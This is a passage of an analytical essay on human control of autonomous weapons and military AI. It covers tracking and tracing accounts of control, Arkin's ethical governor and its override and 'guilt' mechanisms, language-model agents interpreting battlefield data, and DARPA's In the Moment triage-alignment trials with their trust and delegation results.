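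The separate check solves the problem but makes the total largely redundant. Any system that passes on every dimension also reaches the threshold, so the total can rank systems but cannot change which ones pass. The paper's claim that no dimension "can be traded away for a higher total" is true only in the sense that lowering one mark never raises the sum. A high mark can still make up for a low one, as the paper's own example shows. The proposed treaty wording repeats the mistake, because it lets a state escape responsibility for some harms partly because the total exceeded the threshold and does not mention the separate check.

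Strength in one area can sometimes make up for weakness in another. An artillery crew cannot recall a shell, but the lack of an override matters much less if the crew knows where the shell will land and who is there. This is true only because the flight is short and the effect predictable. It would not be true of a program that spreads through networks for months, yet a fixed weight of 0.30 treats both cases alike. Tracking and tracing, by contrast, are both necessary, so neither can make up for the lack of the other.

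Nayak and colleagues connect their audit score with tracing, but a perfect log does not show that anybody understood the system before using it. They acknowledge that they chose the weights themselves rather than deriving them from data. Their imaginary, well-governed defensive system scored 0.91, but three copies of a language model applying the same scoring guide gave it only 0.80 to 0.82, below the 0.875 threshold. The low scores for real operations held up, so the method seems better at identifying poor control than at confirming good control.

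### Whose reasons count?

The tracking condition requires a system to respond to human reasons but does not specify whose. Suppose the officer with the heat-seeking munition had been happy to destroy any vehicle, including farmers' vehicles. The munition would then have done what he wanted, and the same strike on the harvester would have met the condition.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, and they say that such control is necessary but not sufficient for acceptable use. This is sensible for assigning blame, since a war criminal should not be able to plead lack of control. It also means that a treaty requiring only meaningful control would not rule out such an attack.

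People along the chain may also have conflicting reasons. An operator might order a drone to hit a lorry that national policy protects because it carries food. If the drone obeys, it tracks the operator's reasons rather than the policymakers', whereas a drone whose designers programmed it to refuse tracks the policymakers' reasons instead. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes "proximal" tracking, which concerns reasons close to the action, from "distal" tracking, which concerns reasons further back, and notes that a system can be flawless at proximal tracking while failing at distal tracking.

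One reply, which *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* also reports, is that a system must track normative reasons, those that actually count for or against an action, and not just whatever motivates the person giving the orders. The farmer's life counts against the strike whether or not the officer cares, so the munition fails tracking in both versions of the story. The drawback is that people who disagree about ethics will then disagree about whether a weapon is under control. It also becomes harder to say that the war criminal was in control, although he would still be responsible under tracing.

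Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's more practical reply is to settle the question for each kind of system before designing it. A self-driving car should follow traffic law and perhaps some unwritten customs of the road, but not one driver's peculiar interpretation of them. The obvious equivalent for weapons is to follow the commander's intentions only within the laws of war. That would settle the clear cases, including the farmer's, but conscientious commanders could still disagree about how much expected civilian harm is excessive.

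### Too much to ask, or too little

In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (Ethics and Information Technology, 2026), Nathan Wood objects that some versions of meaningful human control are a "ban in disguise". If a person must directly control each attack, no weapon that operates without supervision can qualify, however carefully people use it. Such a rule would also exclude many missile defences.

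Wood also thinks tracking is too demanding a condition. Someone who sets an office thermostat to 72 degrees Fahrenheit controls the temperature, even though the thermostat doesn't account for a visitor whose illness makes a cold room dangerous. If the cold makes the visitor worse, the person who forgot about him is at fault, and nobody would say the thermostat was out of control. Wood adds that wind can push a bullet off course without depriving the shooter of control, and that no law requires weapons to respond to reasons.

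This is a good argument against expecting the machine itself to understand morality. It is weaker against Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who apply tracking to the whole system of people, machines and surroundings and require only that this system respond well enough to the *relevant* reasons. A thermostat in an ordinary office may easily meet that standard. They also agree with Wood that control does not require a person close to the action in time or place, and they allow that highly autonomous weapons might one day be under control if users confine them to suitable operations.

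Wood himself locates control mainly in decisions made before launch. He distinguishes the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon will follow, from the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. For example, an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration might be unable to tell a tank from a bulldozer. Its users could keep it away from building sites, send it out at night when farmers are at home, limit its range and have it switch itself off after an hour. He argues that within such limits the weapon extends its user's will even if nobody can intervene. He excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, because their users could no longer know what they had launched.

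This account risks making control too easy to have. Wood says that a person who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun and is merely using it with criminal negligence. If so, a rule requiring meaningful control would not exclude even blind fire. Yet he also says that users must be competent and able to foresee reasonably well what their weapon will do, and someone who fires blindly cannot foresee where the bullets will land. The competence requirement makes his account more useful, but it is hard to reconcile with the gun example. He could reply that control is only a minimum and that other rules deal with negligence, but then the word "meaningful" adds very little.

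Limits set in advance provide control only to the extent that people can predict what will happen within them. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whom Amoroso and Tamburrini quote, offers an exact test. A commander controls an outcome if she can give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and the outcome would not happen if she didn't give the order. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that she must also be confident that the real battlefield resembles the one she has in mind, which is much harder in a crowded city than at sea. The night-time anti-tank weapon passes the test if the farmers are in fact at home. If they harvest by floodlight that week, the commander's order no longer has the effect she expected.

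Wood is at least as worried about decision-support software. He argues that a person who simply accepts a machine's recommendations is "offloading" their will to it, and so may have less control than someone who thinks hard about where an unsupervised weapon will go before launching it. That is a fair criticism of how officers said they used Lavender. But a commander can also offload judgement before launching an autonomous weapon, for example by trusting software that reports the area is clear.

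## Arkin's ethical governor: writing the laws of war into a machine

Even with careful planning by a commander, an autonomous weapon may meet a situation that nobody foresaw. Between 2007 and 2009, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, proposed that the weapon check every attack against the laws of war just before firing. His "ethical governor" is software that can veto a robot's decision to shoot. The US Army Research Office funded the project, and Arkin's team built a prototype that ran in simulation.

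### Better than soldiers, if not perfect

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin writes that he is convinced robots can behave better than soldiers in war. He does not expect them to behave perfectly, but the improvement would save civilian lives even if they still made mistakes.

Much of Arkin's argument concerns fear and anger. A soldier who is unsure about an approaching figure may shoot first to survive, but a robot can wait because an army can accept losing it. Designers also have no reason to make it want revenge when a comrade dies. He adds that robots could combine information from more sensors than a person can follow. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report their crimes, which might deter some soldiers from committing them.

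Arkin also thinks robots could avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress make new information fit what they already believe. His example is the crew of the USS Vincennes. But trained software has similar faults, as the wolf detector showed.

Arkin took his evidence about soldiers from a survey conducted in Iraq in 2006 by the US Army Surgeon General's office. About 10 per cent of soldiers and marines said they had hit or kicked a non-combatant, or damaged Iraqi property, when it was not necessary. Seventeen per cent agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. The table gives some of the other answers he cited, and figures on torture from the Los Angeles Times article *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*.

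| Answer | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would allow torture to save a comrade's life | 41% | 44% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment*, say that only 44 per cent of soldiers would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person, while Arkin's numbers from the same survey imply 55 per cent.

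They also found signs that training can improve soldiers' conduct. Officers in one US brigade in Iraq led discussions of 60 to 90 minutes about ethical problems, using clips from films such as *Platoon*. Before the training, 13.6 per cent of the soldiers surveyed said they had damaged property unnecessarily. Three months afterwards, 5.0 per cent of a second sample said so. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0 to 58.9 per cent. The study had no untrained group for comparison and relied on soldiers' own accounts, so other changes during the deployment may explain part of the difference. Still, the results count against Arkin's view that it is unrealistic to expect normal people to obey the laws of war in combat, even with training.

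In his evidence to a British parliamentary committee, *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, Enemark objects that supporters of autonomy compare machines with people's past failures and ignore people's potential to improve. He adds that even if each attack became less harmful, faster fighting could make wars escalate more easily and do more harm overall. Arkin's comparison is also incomplete, because he had survey data on soldiers but no record of how an armed robot with a governor behaves in a real war.

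### From a proposed shot to a veto

The governor sits between the software that controls the robot's behaviour and the robot's weapons. Arkin named it after the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines running within safe limits. It turns sensor readings, maps and orders into statements that are either true or false, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" (the area where commanders have authorised attacks). Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe what happens next:

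1. The control software proposes an attack. The governor considers it only if someone has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility, the attack serves a military need, and the robot is certain enough of what the target is.
2. The governor checks the prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If even one applies, the robot may not fire.
3. It checks the obligations, which come from the rules of engagement. At least one must call for the attack, so it isn't enough that the target is lawful.
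4. It searches through the available weapons, aiming patterns and release points for a combination likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians.
5. If the expected harm is acceptable for a target of that importance, the robot fires. Otherwise the governor blocks the shot. When a prohibition is the reason, it also tells the operator which one.

The whole test fits in one line of logic:

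fire = D and not (F₁ or F₂ or …) and (O₁ or O₂ or …) and P

D means the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. Each F is a prohibition that applies, each O is an obligation that applies, and P means the expected civilian harm is acceptable.

Arkin intended the robot to hold fire when in doubt, and it mostly would. If programmers forget to include an obligation, the robot passes up a lawful attack, but if they forget a prohibition, it may carry out an unlawful one because nothing in the formula will stop it.

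### Fighters at a cemetery

Arkin's team based a simulation on a 2006 incident in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. In the simulation, a drone flies a set route and may attack gatherings of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside a kill zone. The team set the drone's control software to attack every enemy target it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor.

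The drone finds enemy fighters at a funeral inside a kill zone, and the control software orders an attack. The governor records that the target is an identified group of enemy troops, is in the kill zone, and is close to a cultural landmark, the cemetery. One prohibition reads "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark". Both conditions are true, so the governor blocks the attack before comparing any weapons and gives the commander the reason.

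This shows that the logic works when the facts are right, but the simulation supplied those facts, including which people were fighters and where the cemetery was. The rule protects the place rather than the people in it. If the funeral had been in an open field, any relatives among the mourners would have depended on the governor's estimate of civilian harm. If the fighters had been firing rockets from among the graves, the rule would still have protected them, even though the laws of war can allow an attack on a civilian object while the enemy is using it, as with the bus that carries troops.

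### The adviser, the override and "guilt"

Arkin wanted a person to accept responsibility before each mission. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes a "responsibility adviser" that first checks the operator's identity and training. The operator chooses a mission that a commander has already approved, then reads and accepts each obligation to use force, illustrated with real cases. The adviser displays any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility.

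This partly meets the tracing condition, since a named person has at least read what the robot may do. But clicking through screens is poor evidence that the person understood it. In the team's feasibility test, an experimenter played an inexperienced user, and the test showed only that the right warnings appeared.

The operator can also override the governor. One person can stop an attack immediately. To allow an attack that the governor has forbidden, the system must first show which rules the attack would break, and two people must then each send a coded authorisation. The system then reports the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues say it may be wiser to leave out the option to allow forbidden attacks.

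Arkin's design uses the same override command to stop a strike the governor permits and to allow one it forbids. This is a flaw because the command reverses whatever the governor has decided. If an operator tries to stop a permitted strike just as the governor withdraws permission, the command would authorize the strike instead. The rule requiring two people should catch this, but a separate stop command would be safer.

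Another component, the ethical adaptor, takes weapons away from a robot that has done more harm than it predicted. It keeps a running total called "guilt", though the robot feels nothing. The total cannot fall during a mission unless an operator intervenes. As it rises, the robot loses its most destructive weapons first. When the total reaches 100, the robot loses all its weapons until people have reviewed what happened.

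In one simulation a robot helicopter bombs an enemy unit, expecting no civilian harm. Ground troops then find two dead civilians, and the robot detects a badly damaged building. The adaptor counts 1 point for each civilian death, 50 for underestimating civilian deaths by one level and 25 for doing the same with damage to buildings. It multiplies the total by 0.75 because the mission is of medium importance:

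0.75 × [(2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

This is enough to disable the bombs. The helicopter attacks its next target with missiles and kills more civilians than it predicted, which disables the rest of its weapons.

The adaptor would help with Scharre's worry about a fully autonomous Patriot repeating its mistakes, but it acts only after people have died, and only if the robot finds out. The team chose the guilt values arbitrarily for the demonstration, but they show how much moral judgement a designer can put into a setting. Any friendly death adds infinite guilt, while civilian deaths within the mission's allowance add 1 point each before scaling. With those weights alone, disabling every weapon in a medium-importance mission would take 134 such civilian deaths.

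### Recognising what is there

A governor needs three kinds of judgement that soldiers exercise: identifying people and objects, applying standards such as "excessive" harm, and deciding when to set a rule aside. Arkin's algorithm calls for friendly troops to take prisoners if a target has surrendered or is wounded, but it assumes the robot can recognise surrender and injury. Arkin and colleagues admit that accurate identification was beyond the technology of the time in most situations, but they expected machines to surpass people eventually because of faster processing and more sensors.

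Better sensors may not be enough, because the same physical facts can mean different things. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argued that telling a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter requires understanding the person's intentions. Enemark says that detecting a rifle-shaped object does not establish who is carrying it or why. A boy who points a plastic rifle at a patrol may match every feature in a fighter's profile, but a soldier might notice the boy's friends laughing and realize he is playing.

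Arkin has a good reply about the toy gun. The robot does not need to protect itself, so it can let the boy aim at it while it takes a closer look. The reply is weaker if the boy seems to be aiming at nearby soldiers, because Arkin would allow the robot to defend them. Waiting also helps only if the robot can eventually get the information it needs.

### Deciding what is excessive

In another of the team's simulations, an enemy convoy was between a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a taxi. The programmers had written a table that set how much civilian harm was acceptable, using five levels of military importance and four levels of harm. At the second-lowest level of importance, for example, the table allowed low harm but not medium. The governor found a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

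The roboticist Noel Sharkey, whose scale of control Amoroso and Tamburrini adapted, calls this kind of search the easy proportionality problem. The hard problem is deciding whether the target is worth the expected deaths. In Arkin's prototype, the programmers made that decision when they filled in the table. The Israeli army reportedly did something similar when it set a limit on how many civilians a strike on a junior militant could kill.

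Enemark argues that no calculation can weigh a human life against a military objective, because the two have no common unit. Commanders have no common unit either, and a table at least applies the same standard every time and lets lawyers see what it is. But a commander can consider facts that the table omits. For example, destroying a convoy may matter a great deal in the morning but hardly at all after the enemy has offered a truce.

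The philosopher Peter Asaro argues in *Droits de l'homme, automatisation et déshumanisation des prises de décisions létales* (2012) that the laws of war implicitly require human judgement. If so, a governor that always reached the same answers as a good commander would still not satisfy the law, apart from any objection based on human dignity. Arkin's team replied to an earlier version of Asaro's views, which concerned responsibility, that the governor's morality comes from people, through international conventions, and that the people who write and translate its rules are responsible for them. This explains where the rules come from, but it does not show that anyone has judged the particular attack.

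Sharkey (2012) concluded that states should prohibit autonomous weapons. Arkin, in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, called a ban premature and argued for introducing the weapons slowly and under restrictions.

### Knowing when a rule should yield

Sometimes obeying a rule is wrong. Enemark points out that soldiers have disobeyed orders for a greater good and spared enemies they were entitled to kill. He thinks AI is incapable of this.

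Arkin's team did not want a robot to break rules on its own initiative, because it would then be unclear who was responsible. They followed the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who thought leaders could override the laws of war only when facing "imminent catastrophe" and had to bear the guilt for doing so. In their design, the robot therefore follows the rules unless a person makes an exception.

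This answer is sensible as long as people can reach the robot. If jamming has cut the link, nobody can call off a lawful attack out of mercy. Nor can anyone authorise an exception, but that matters less because the robot then errs towards not firing. Requiring an obligation before every attack also offers some protection, because commanders can choose not to order attacks on, say, retreating conscripts, but they have to think of this before the mission.

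### Who wants the governor to work?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argues in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011) that comparing the ethical governor to a steam engine's governor hides a conflict of interest. The owner of a steam engine wants its governor to work, since an engine that runs too fast may wreck itself. An army wants its robots to obey the law, but it also wants to win, and a strict governor could make winning harder. In an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, Matthias said autonomous war robots would be defensible only in an alternative universe.

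Arkin's main protection against such abuse is the record of overrides. He told the science writer Paul Hyman that he hoped sending these records to military lawyers would discourage illegal attacks. But an army that wanted a more permissive robot could raise the acceptable level of harm before the mission, and then nobody would need to override it. Outsiders would have to inspect the settings as well as the overrides.

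Arkin has a better answer to an argument Matthias made in 2004, in the paper that introduced the responsibility gap. Matthias said that operators cannot fairly be held responsible for a machine that learns, because they cannot predict what it will do. Arkin's team kept opaque forms of machine learning out of the governor. Its rules are explicit, they do not change through learning during a mission, and the operator sees any changes before the next mission. Matthias accepted that people can check and correct explicit rules. However, this answer does not cover the software that identifies targets, which may have learned from examples.

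The Pentagon's plans for the governor were unclear. Arkin told Hyman that researchers hand in a finished project and "get little or no feedback". He told Weng, another interviewer, that his team had developed a version of the governor for health care.

### When the machine does the interpreting

One of the "daunting problems" Arkin listed was turning the laws of war into a form that machines can use. His 2009 governor could use only the statements that its programmers had anticipated. Language models have made part of this problem much easier, because they can work directly from orders and reports in ordinary language. Davidovic describes how an agent built on such a model might compare a drone's view of four vehicles, a patrol's report of "a small convoy" and an intercepted fuel request for a different number of trucks, and treat the mismatch as a clue.

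This should help with recognition when the answer requires combining several sources. An agent might connect the boy with the rifle to a patrol's note that children play war games in that street. It helps less when nobody has recorded the relevant fact or when the answer depends solely on what a stranger intends.

Judging what is excessive has not become easier in the same way. A language model can list the considerations on each side but may still weigh them wrongly, and Sari reported in 2026 that proportionality judgements were still widely thought to be beyond current systems. A model can also produce reasons for making an exception to a rule, but Arkin's objection still applies because it was about who would be responsible.

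The new flexibility also weakens his reply to Matthias. In Arkin's design, people set the required level of certainty before the mission and can read every rule. Davidovic imagines an agent that remembers how tree shade once changed the apparent colour of an enemy vehicle. The next time, it might accept a lower level of certainty or send another sensor to check. Either choice could be reasonable, but the agent makes it. Even if programmers write an explicit rule about when to consult a person, a language model will interpret what the rule requires. The agent's memory also changes as it works, so it may respond differently to two situations that look identical to an observer. The observer then cannot tell whether the agent had more information or made a mistake.

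Davidovic concludes that interpretation has passed from people to the machine, even if a person approves the strike. She compares the approver to a prosecutor who charges an innocent man mainly because a police officer left out the man's alibi. Commanders have always depended on staff who choose what to show them, so selection alone cannot be the problem. But investigators can question an officer and hold them responsible, which is much harder to do with an agent. Davidovic also doubts that people could monitor such agents in real time without other AI tools, which would themselves do some interpreting.

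Her argument is conceptual and does not measure how often agents misread a battlefield. She also says it is unclear how far militaries have gone in using agents to combine battlefield data. Militaries clearly intend to go further. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for developing agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and a Pentagon office offered a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct groups of autonomous vehicles in plain language.

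Davidovic considers a ban on these uses unrealistic. Among other measures, she recommends new testing methods and keeping some parts of the control software separate from the language model. A governor like Arkin's could be one of those parts, but its protection would depend on the source of its facts. A rule against bombing near a cemetery would still work if the governor took the cemetery's location from a map the agent could not alter. A limit on the mission's area or duration would work in the same way. But a rule against attacking civilians would not be an independent check if the agent decided who was a civilian.

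## DARPA's In the Moment programme: giving a machine a medic's priorities

Arkin's ethical governor could use only answers that people had written down beforehand, such as the table that set how much civilian harm was acceptable. In 2022 the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced In the Moment, a programme for decisions on which experts disagree. Its researchers measure how a particular person makes hard choices, tune software to choose the same way, and test whether people will hand decisions over to it.

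The main test case is triage, the sorting of casualties by priority when medics cannot treat everyone at once. The US Army uses four categories (Simons Center, 2026). "Immediate" patients need care at once to save life, limb or eyesight, while "delayed" patients can wait at little extra risk. "Minimal" patients need limited treatment and can soon return to duty. "Expectant" patients are so badly hurt that only complicated and prolonged treatment would improve their chances. Medics still have to decide which of two immediate patients to treat first, or whether to leave one patient to look for others.

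Triage software is not a weapon, so Directive 3000.09 does not cover it. But Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* that the same methods could apply to rules of engagement, which govern when soldiers may use force.

### Decisions without an agreed answer

DARPA is interested in decisions where trusted experts disagree, time is short and important values conflict, whereas engineers normally test AI against answers that people agree on, such as whether a photograph contains a dog. In DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022), Matt Turek, the programme's manager, says the developers of a self-driving car can set in advance how much risk it takes because the rules of the road rarely change, but a commander's intentions may change from one situation to the next.

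Turek took the idea for a test from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about the exact edge of an organ, so researchers check whether software draws an outline within the range that experts draw. In the Moment would similarly check whether a machine's choices fall within the range of medics' choices. The analogy has a weakness because experts' outlines probably cluster around the organ's real edge, whereas medics' choices only show what medics tend to do, which may include a prejudice many of them share.

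In its call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), DARPA asked for algorithms that could make these decisions with the human off the loop, and excluded designs that needed a person in or on the loop to make the difficult decisions. It suggested that soldiers with little medical training might carry software modelled on a group of experienced triage experts, or that the commander of a combat hospital might tune software to their own way of deciding.

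The hospital version comes closer to meeting the tracing condition. DARPA expects that the commander would probably be responsible for the software's decisions, and the commander would have helped tune it. A soldier in the field would be following the priorities of people they had never met, and might not know enough medicine to notice a mistake.

In DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), Turek described a somewhat larger role for people than he had the year before. He expected the research to support both fully automated systems and semi-automated ones that people could override.

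The argument for leaving people out of triage decisions is that casualties may arrive faster than anyone can assess them. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, give the example of the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, after which one hospital received more than 200 people with gunshot wounds. They argue that some decisions must be made within seconds, when human oversight would cause unacceptable delays. But faster sorting helps only if sorting is what delays treatment, and that hospital's staff worked for several hours. Patients ranked by software still need somebody to treat them, and a trained medic beside a patient can often see that the ranking is wrong.

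### The four attributes

The programme's researchers try to describe a person's priorities with a few measurable tendencies, called decision-making attributes. DARPA's *Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) defines them as factors other than competence and expertise that shape an expert's hard decisions. For example, two equally skilled medics might differ in how much information they want before acting.

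McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, tested four attributes:

- *merit focus*: how far someone gives priority to patients according to their moral responsibility for what happened, for example by treating the victim of an attack before the attacker;
- *affiliation focus*: how far someone gives priority to patients with closer ties to their own military unit;
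- *personal safety*: how far someone puts their own safety first when triage is dangerous;
- *search or stay*: how far someone prefers looking for more casualties to treating the ones already found.

Other trials used different attributes, including preferences for saving the most lives, for patients likely to live well afterwards, and for the success of the mission. DARPA confirmed in 2025 that there was no standard list of attributes. In a later call for research, DARPA still treated it as a hypothesis that researchers can identify these attributes, measure them and link them to people's decisions.

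### Ten answers and a vote

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of the method. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes: following protocol, fairness, avoiding risk, continuing to care for current patients, rewarding moral merit, and doing the most good overall. They labelled the choices in each scenario as showing a high or low level of an attribute, and at least one other researcher checked the labels.

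The team then wrote two prompts for each attribute, one describing a decision-maker who had a lot of it and the other describing one who had very little. The model answered each scenario five times with each prompt. If the target was high fairness, each answer under the high-fairness prompt counted as a vote for the option chosen, and each answer under the low-fairness prompt counted as a vote against it.

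Suppose a medic must choose between a badly wounded stranger and a friend with a lighter wound, and the target is high fairness. The model might answer like this:

| | Stranger | Friend |
|---|---|---|
| Five answers with the high-fairness prompt | 2 | 3 |
| Five answers with the low-fairness prompt | 0 | 5 |
| Score (first row minus second) | +2 | −2 |

The software treats the stranger first, although eight of the ten answers favoured the friend. When there are only two choices, the vote selects whichever one gets a larger share of the answers under the prompt for the target than under the other prompt. This corrects for a model that favours the friend whatever its instructions, but the final decision may be one that only a minority of answers supported under either prompt.

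The best results came from Llama 2 13B, a language model released in 2023. On low targets, its choices matched the label 50.6 per cent of the time without any prompt about attributes, 76.1 per cent with the prompt alone and 86.4 per cent with voting. On high targets, the figures were 49.4, 79.6 and 83.0 per cent. The starting figures are close to 50 per cent partly because of how the test is scored. A model that is not given the target makes the same choice either way, so its high and low scores add up to 100. Another model, Falcon 7B, hardly improved.

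These scores measure whether a model can follow a description of an attribute in scenarios that Hu and colleagues designed to have obvious labels, not whether it would decide like a real medic. Some attributes also had very few scenarios, with only three for following protocol.

*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) tested four newer general-purpose models on the same dataset. With prompts but no voting, the models averaged between 65.7 and 75.3 per cent, no better than Llama 2 13B with prompts alone, though the two teams used different settings. A system built specifically to judge values reached 82.6 per cent. Other researchers have adopted parts of the work. *DecisionFlow* (2025) tested another technique on the triage attributes, and *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025) used weighted voting with GPT-5.

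Kitware, the contractor whose researchers led the 2024 study, later stopped having the language model make the choice. In *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), the model scores every option from 0 to 1 on each attribute, and a simple calculation picks the option closest to the target. If the target for affiliation focus is 0.2, the software picks an option that scores 0.1 over one that scores 0.9. Reviewers can then see whether an odd decision came from a bad score or from the target somebody set. DARPA now describes the programme as research on aligning "super intelligence" with individual humans, although the trials so far have used much more ordinary systems.

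### Does agreement produce trust?

Cohn and colleagues ran an early trial with 32 people, including military medics, emergency doctors, nurses and paramedics. Participants answered triage questions designed to reveal how much they valued saving the most lives and patients' later quality of life. They then saw decisions by unnamed decision-makers and rated how much they trusted each one. The researchers turned each set of answers into a curve showing how often that decision-maker leaned each way, and compared the participant's curve with the AI's. How closely the curves matched did not significantly predict trust for either attribute.

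The profiles may have been too rough. Cohn and colleagues had estimated that an accurate one needed 30 to 50 questions per scenario, but this trial used only about 12 per attribute. For the next trial, the team made the scenarios clearer by adding an injury severity score for each patient. Agreement then predicted trust for saving the most lives, but not for quality of life. It predicted trust for both only after the team rescored the same answers with a new method. This result is promising, but researchers who change the scoring after seeing the results can mistake chance for a pattern, so the team needed to repeat the test with new participants.

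Smith and colleagues studied 263 civilians with no medical training. When an AI had made the same choice as a participant in a similar scenario, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great. Explaining the AI's choices made no statistically significant difference to trust. The researchers suggest that explanations helped most when people already agreed with the AI, but their regression does not support this.

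The trial by McVay and colleagues is more relevant to the military. They recruited 75 people, mostly combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, and reported results for 64. The team measured each participant's attributes, then showed them decisions by one AI tuned to be like them, one tuned to be unlike them and a baseline with no such tuning.

Participants trusted an AI more if its choices resembled their own, but the link was weak, with a correlation of 0.22 when the AI was tuned on one attribute and 0.23 when it was tuned on several. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation in trust that agreement accounted for, which was only about 5 per cent. DARPA's preliminary targets had been 0.3 for the first phase and 0.5 for the second, using a slightly different kind of correlation.

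The results for delegation were stronger. When participants had to choose which AI to delegate to, they preferred the aligned one to the baseline 85 per cent of the time. This is compatible with the weak correlation, because a medic may trust two decision-makers almost equally and still consistently pick the one slightly more like themselves.

McVay and colleagues also report an odds ratio of 2.75. If a participant was equally likely to choose either AI, one extra unit of agreement would raise the chance of choosing the aligned one from 50 to about 73 per cent. They do not state how large a unit is, so the size of this effect is hard to judge.

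### What 85 per cent means

The 85 per cent matches the preliminary target DARPA set for the second phase, although another passage in the same call gives the target as 80 per cent. Participants compared two machines and could not answer that they would rather decide for themselves or ask another medic. DARPA's original plan included decisions by a human triage professional as a control, but McVay and colleagues report no such comparison.

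A medic could prefer the aligned AI to the baseline every time and still not want either used on a patient. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes DARPA's goal as raising the share of human decisions delegated to AI from 60 to 85 per cent. The call for proposals set a much more modest goal, applying those percentages to how often people preferred the aligned algorithm to the baseline.

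The test may also have made the difference between the AIs unusually easy to notice. McVay and colleagues found that the gap between the aligned and baseline AIs was larger than the variation in people's own attribute scores. In a real unit, a medic might have to choose between systems or colleagues whose priorities were much more similar.

There is some evidence that the attributes reflect how people act as well as how they answer a questionnaire. McVay and colleagues say that people's scores predicted what they did in a freer virtual-reality exercise, including the order in which they treated patients and whom they evacuated, but they do not report how strong these effects were.

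### The British trials

In October 2025, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) used DARPA's equipment and methods in trials with military medics at Colchester and Brize Norton. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* lists four attributes: merit focus, affiliation focus, potential quality of life and quantity of life. Researchers measured participants' priorities first on a computer and then in mass-casualty events in virtual reality. Participants reviewed decisions by a supposed lead medic whose priorities either matched or conflicted with their own, and decided whether they would delegate to that medic.

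Dstl told its participants only afterwards that the lead medic was an AI, and Cohn and colleagues had also kept this from theirs. Hiding it is a sensible way to isolate the effect of shared priorities, because some people like or dislike AI whatever it decides. However, the trials then measure whether people would delegate to a stranger who thinks as they do, not whether they would knowingly delegate to a machine. A second round of ratings, after participants learned that the medic was an AI, would help to answer that.

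Dstl announced the trials in March 2026 without giving results, and none appear to have come out since.

### Telling priorities from mistakes

Trust ratings and willingness to delegate cannot show that an AI makes good decisions, because people may agree with a decision-maker when both are wrong. A medic who underestimates a chest wound may trust an AI that makes the same mistake and distrust one that catches it. Willingness to delegate can also reflect automation bias.

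A person's choices also do not always reveal their values. A medic who treats a comrade first may be favouring him or think his injuries are worse. The injury scores that Cohn and colleagues added should reduce this confusion, but they cannot remove it if medics interpret the same score differently.

Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, separated the two in ordinary emergency medicine. They gave language models written descriptions of patients and asked how likely each patient was to need emergency care. In a separate query, they asked whether to send the patient to an emergency department. Comparing the answers shows how heavily a model weighs a missed emergency against a needless referral.

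If a missed emergency is *r* times as costly as a needless referral and the chance of an emergency is *p*, staying at home has an expected cost of *rp*, while going to hospital has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Sending the patient is better when:

p > 1 / (1 + r)

If missing an emergency is five times as bad as making an unnecessary referral, the model should refer anyone with more than a one-in-six chance of needing emergency care. If it is only half as bad, the threshold rises to two in three.

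An earlier study found that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, identified only 48 per cent of clear emergencies, while sending about 10 per cent of other patients to hospital unnecessarily. Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, the model that reportedly powered the service, and found that it was good at ranking patients by how likely they were to need emergency care. When they told it that missed emergencies were five or ten times as bad as needless referrals, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly half, with no increase in needless referrals. Much of the problem therefore seems to have been the model's priorities, although the service also caught fewer emergencies than the model's probability estimates should have allowed.

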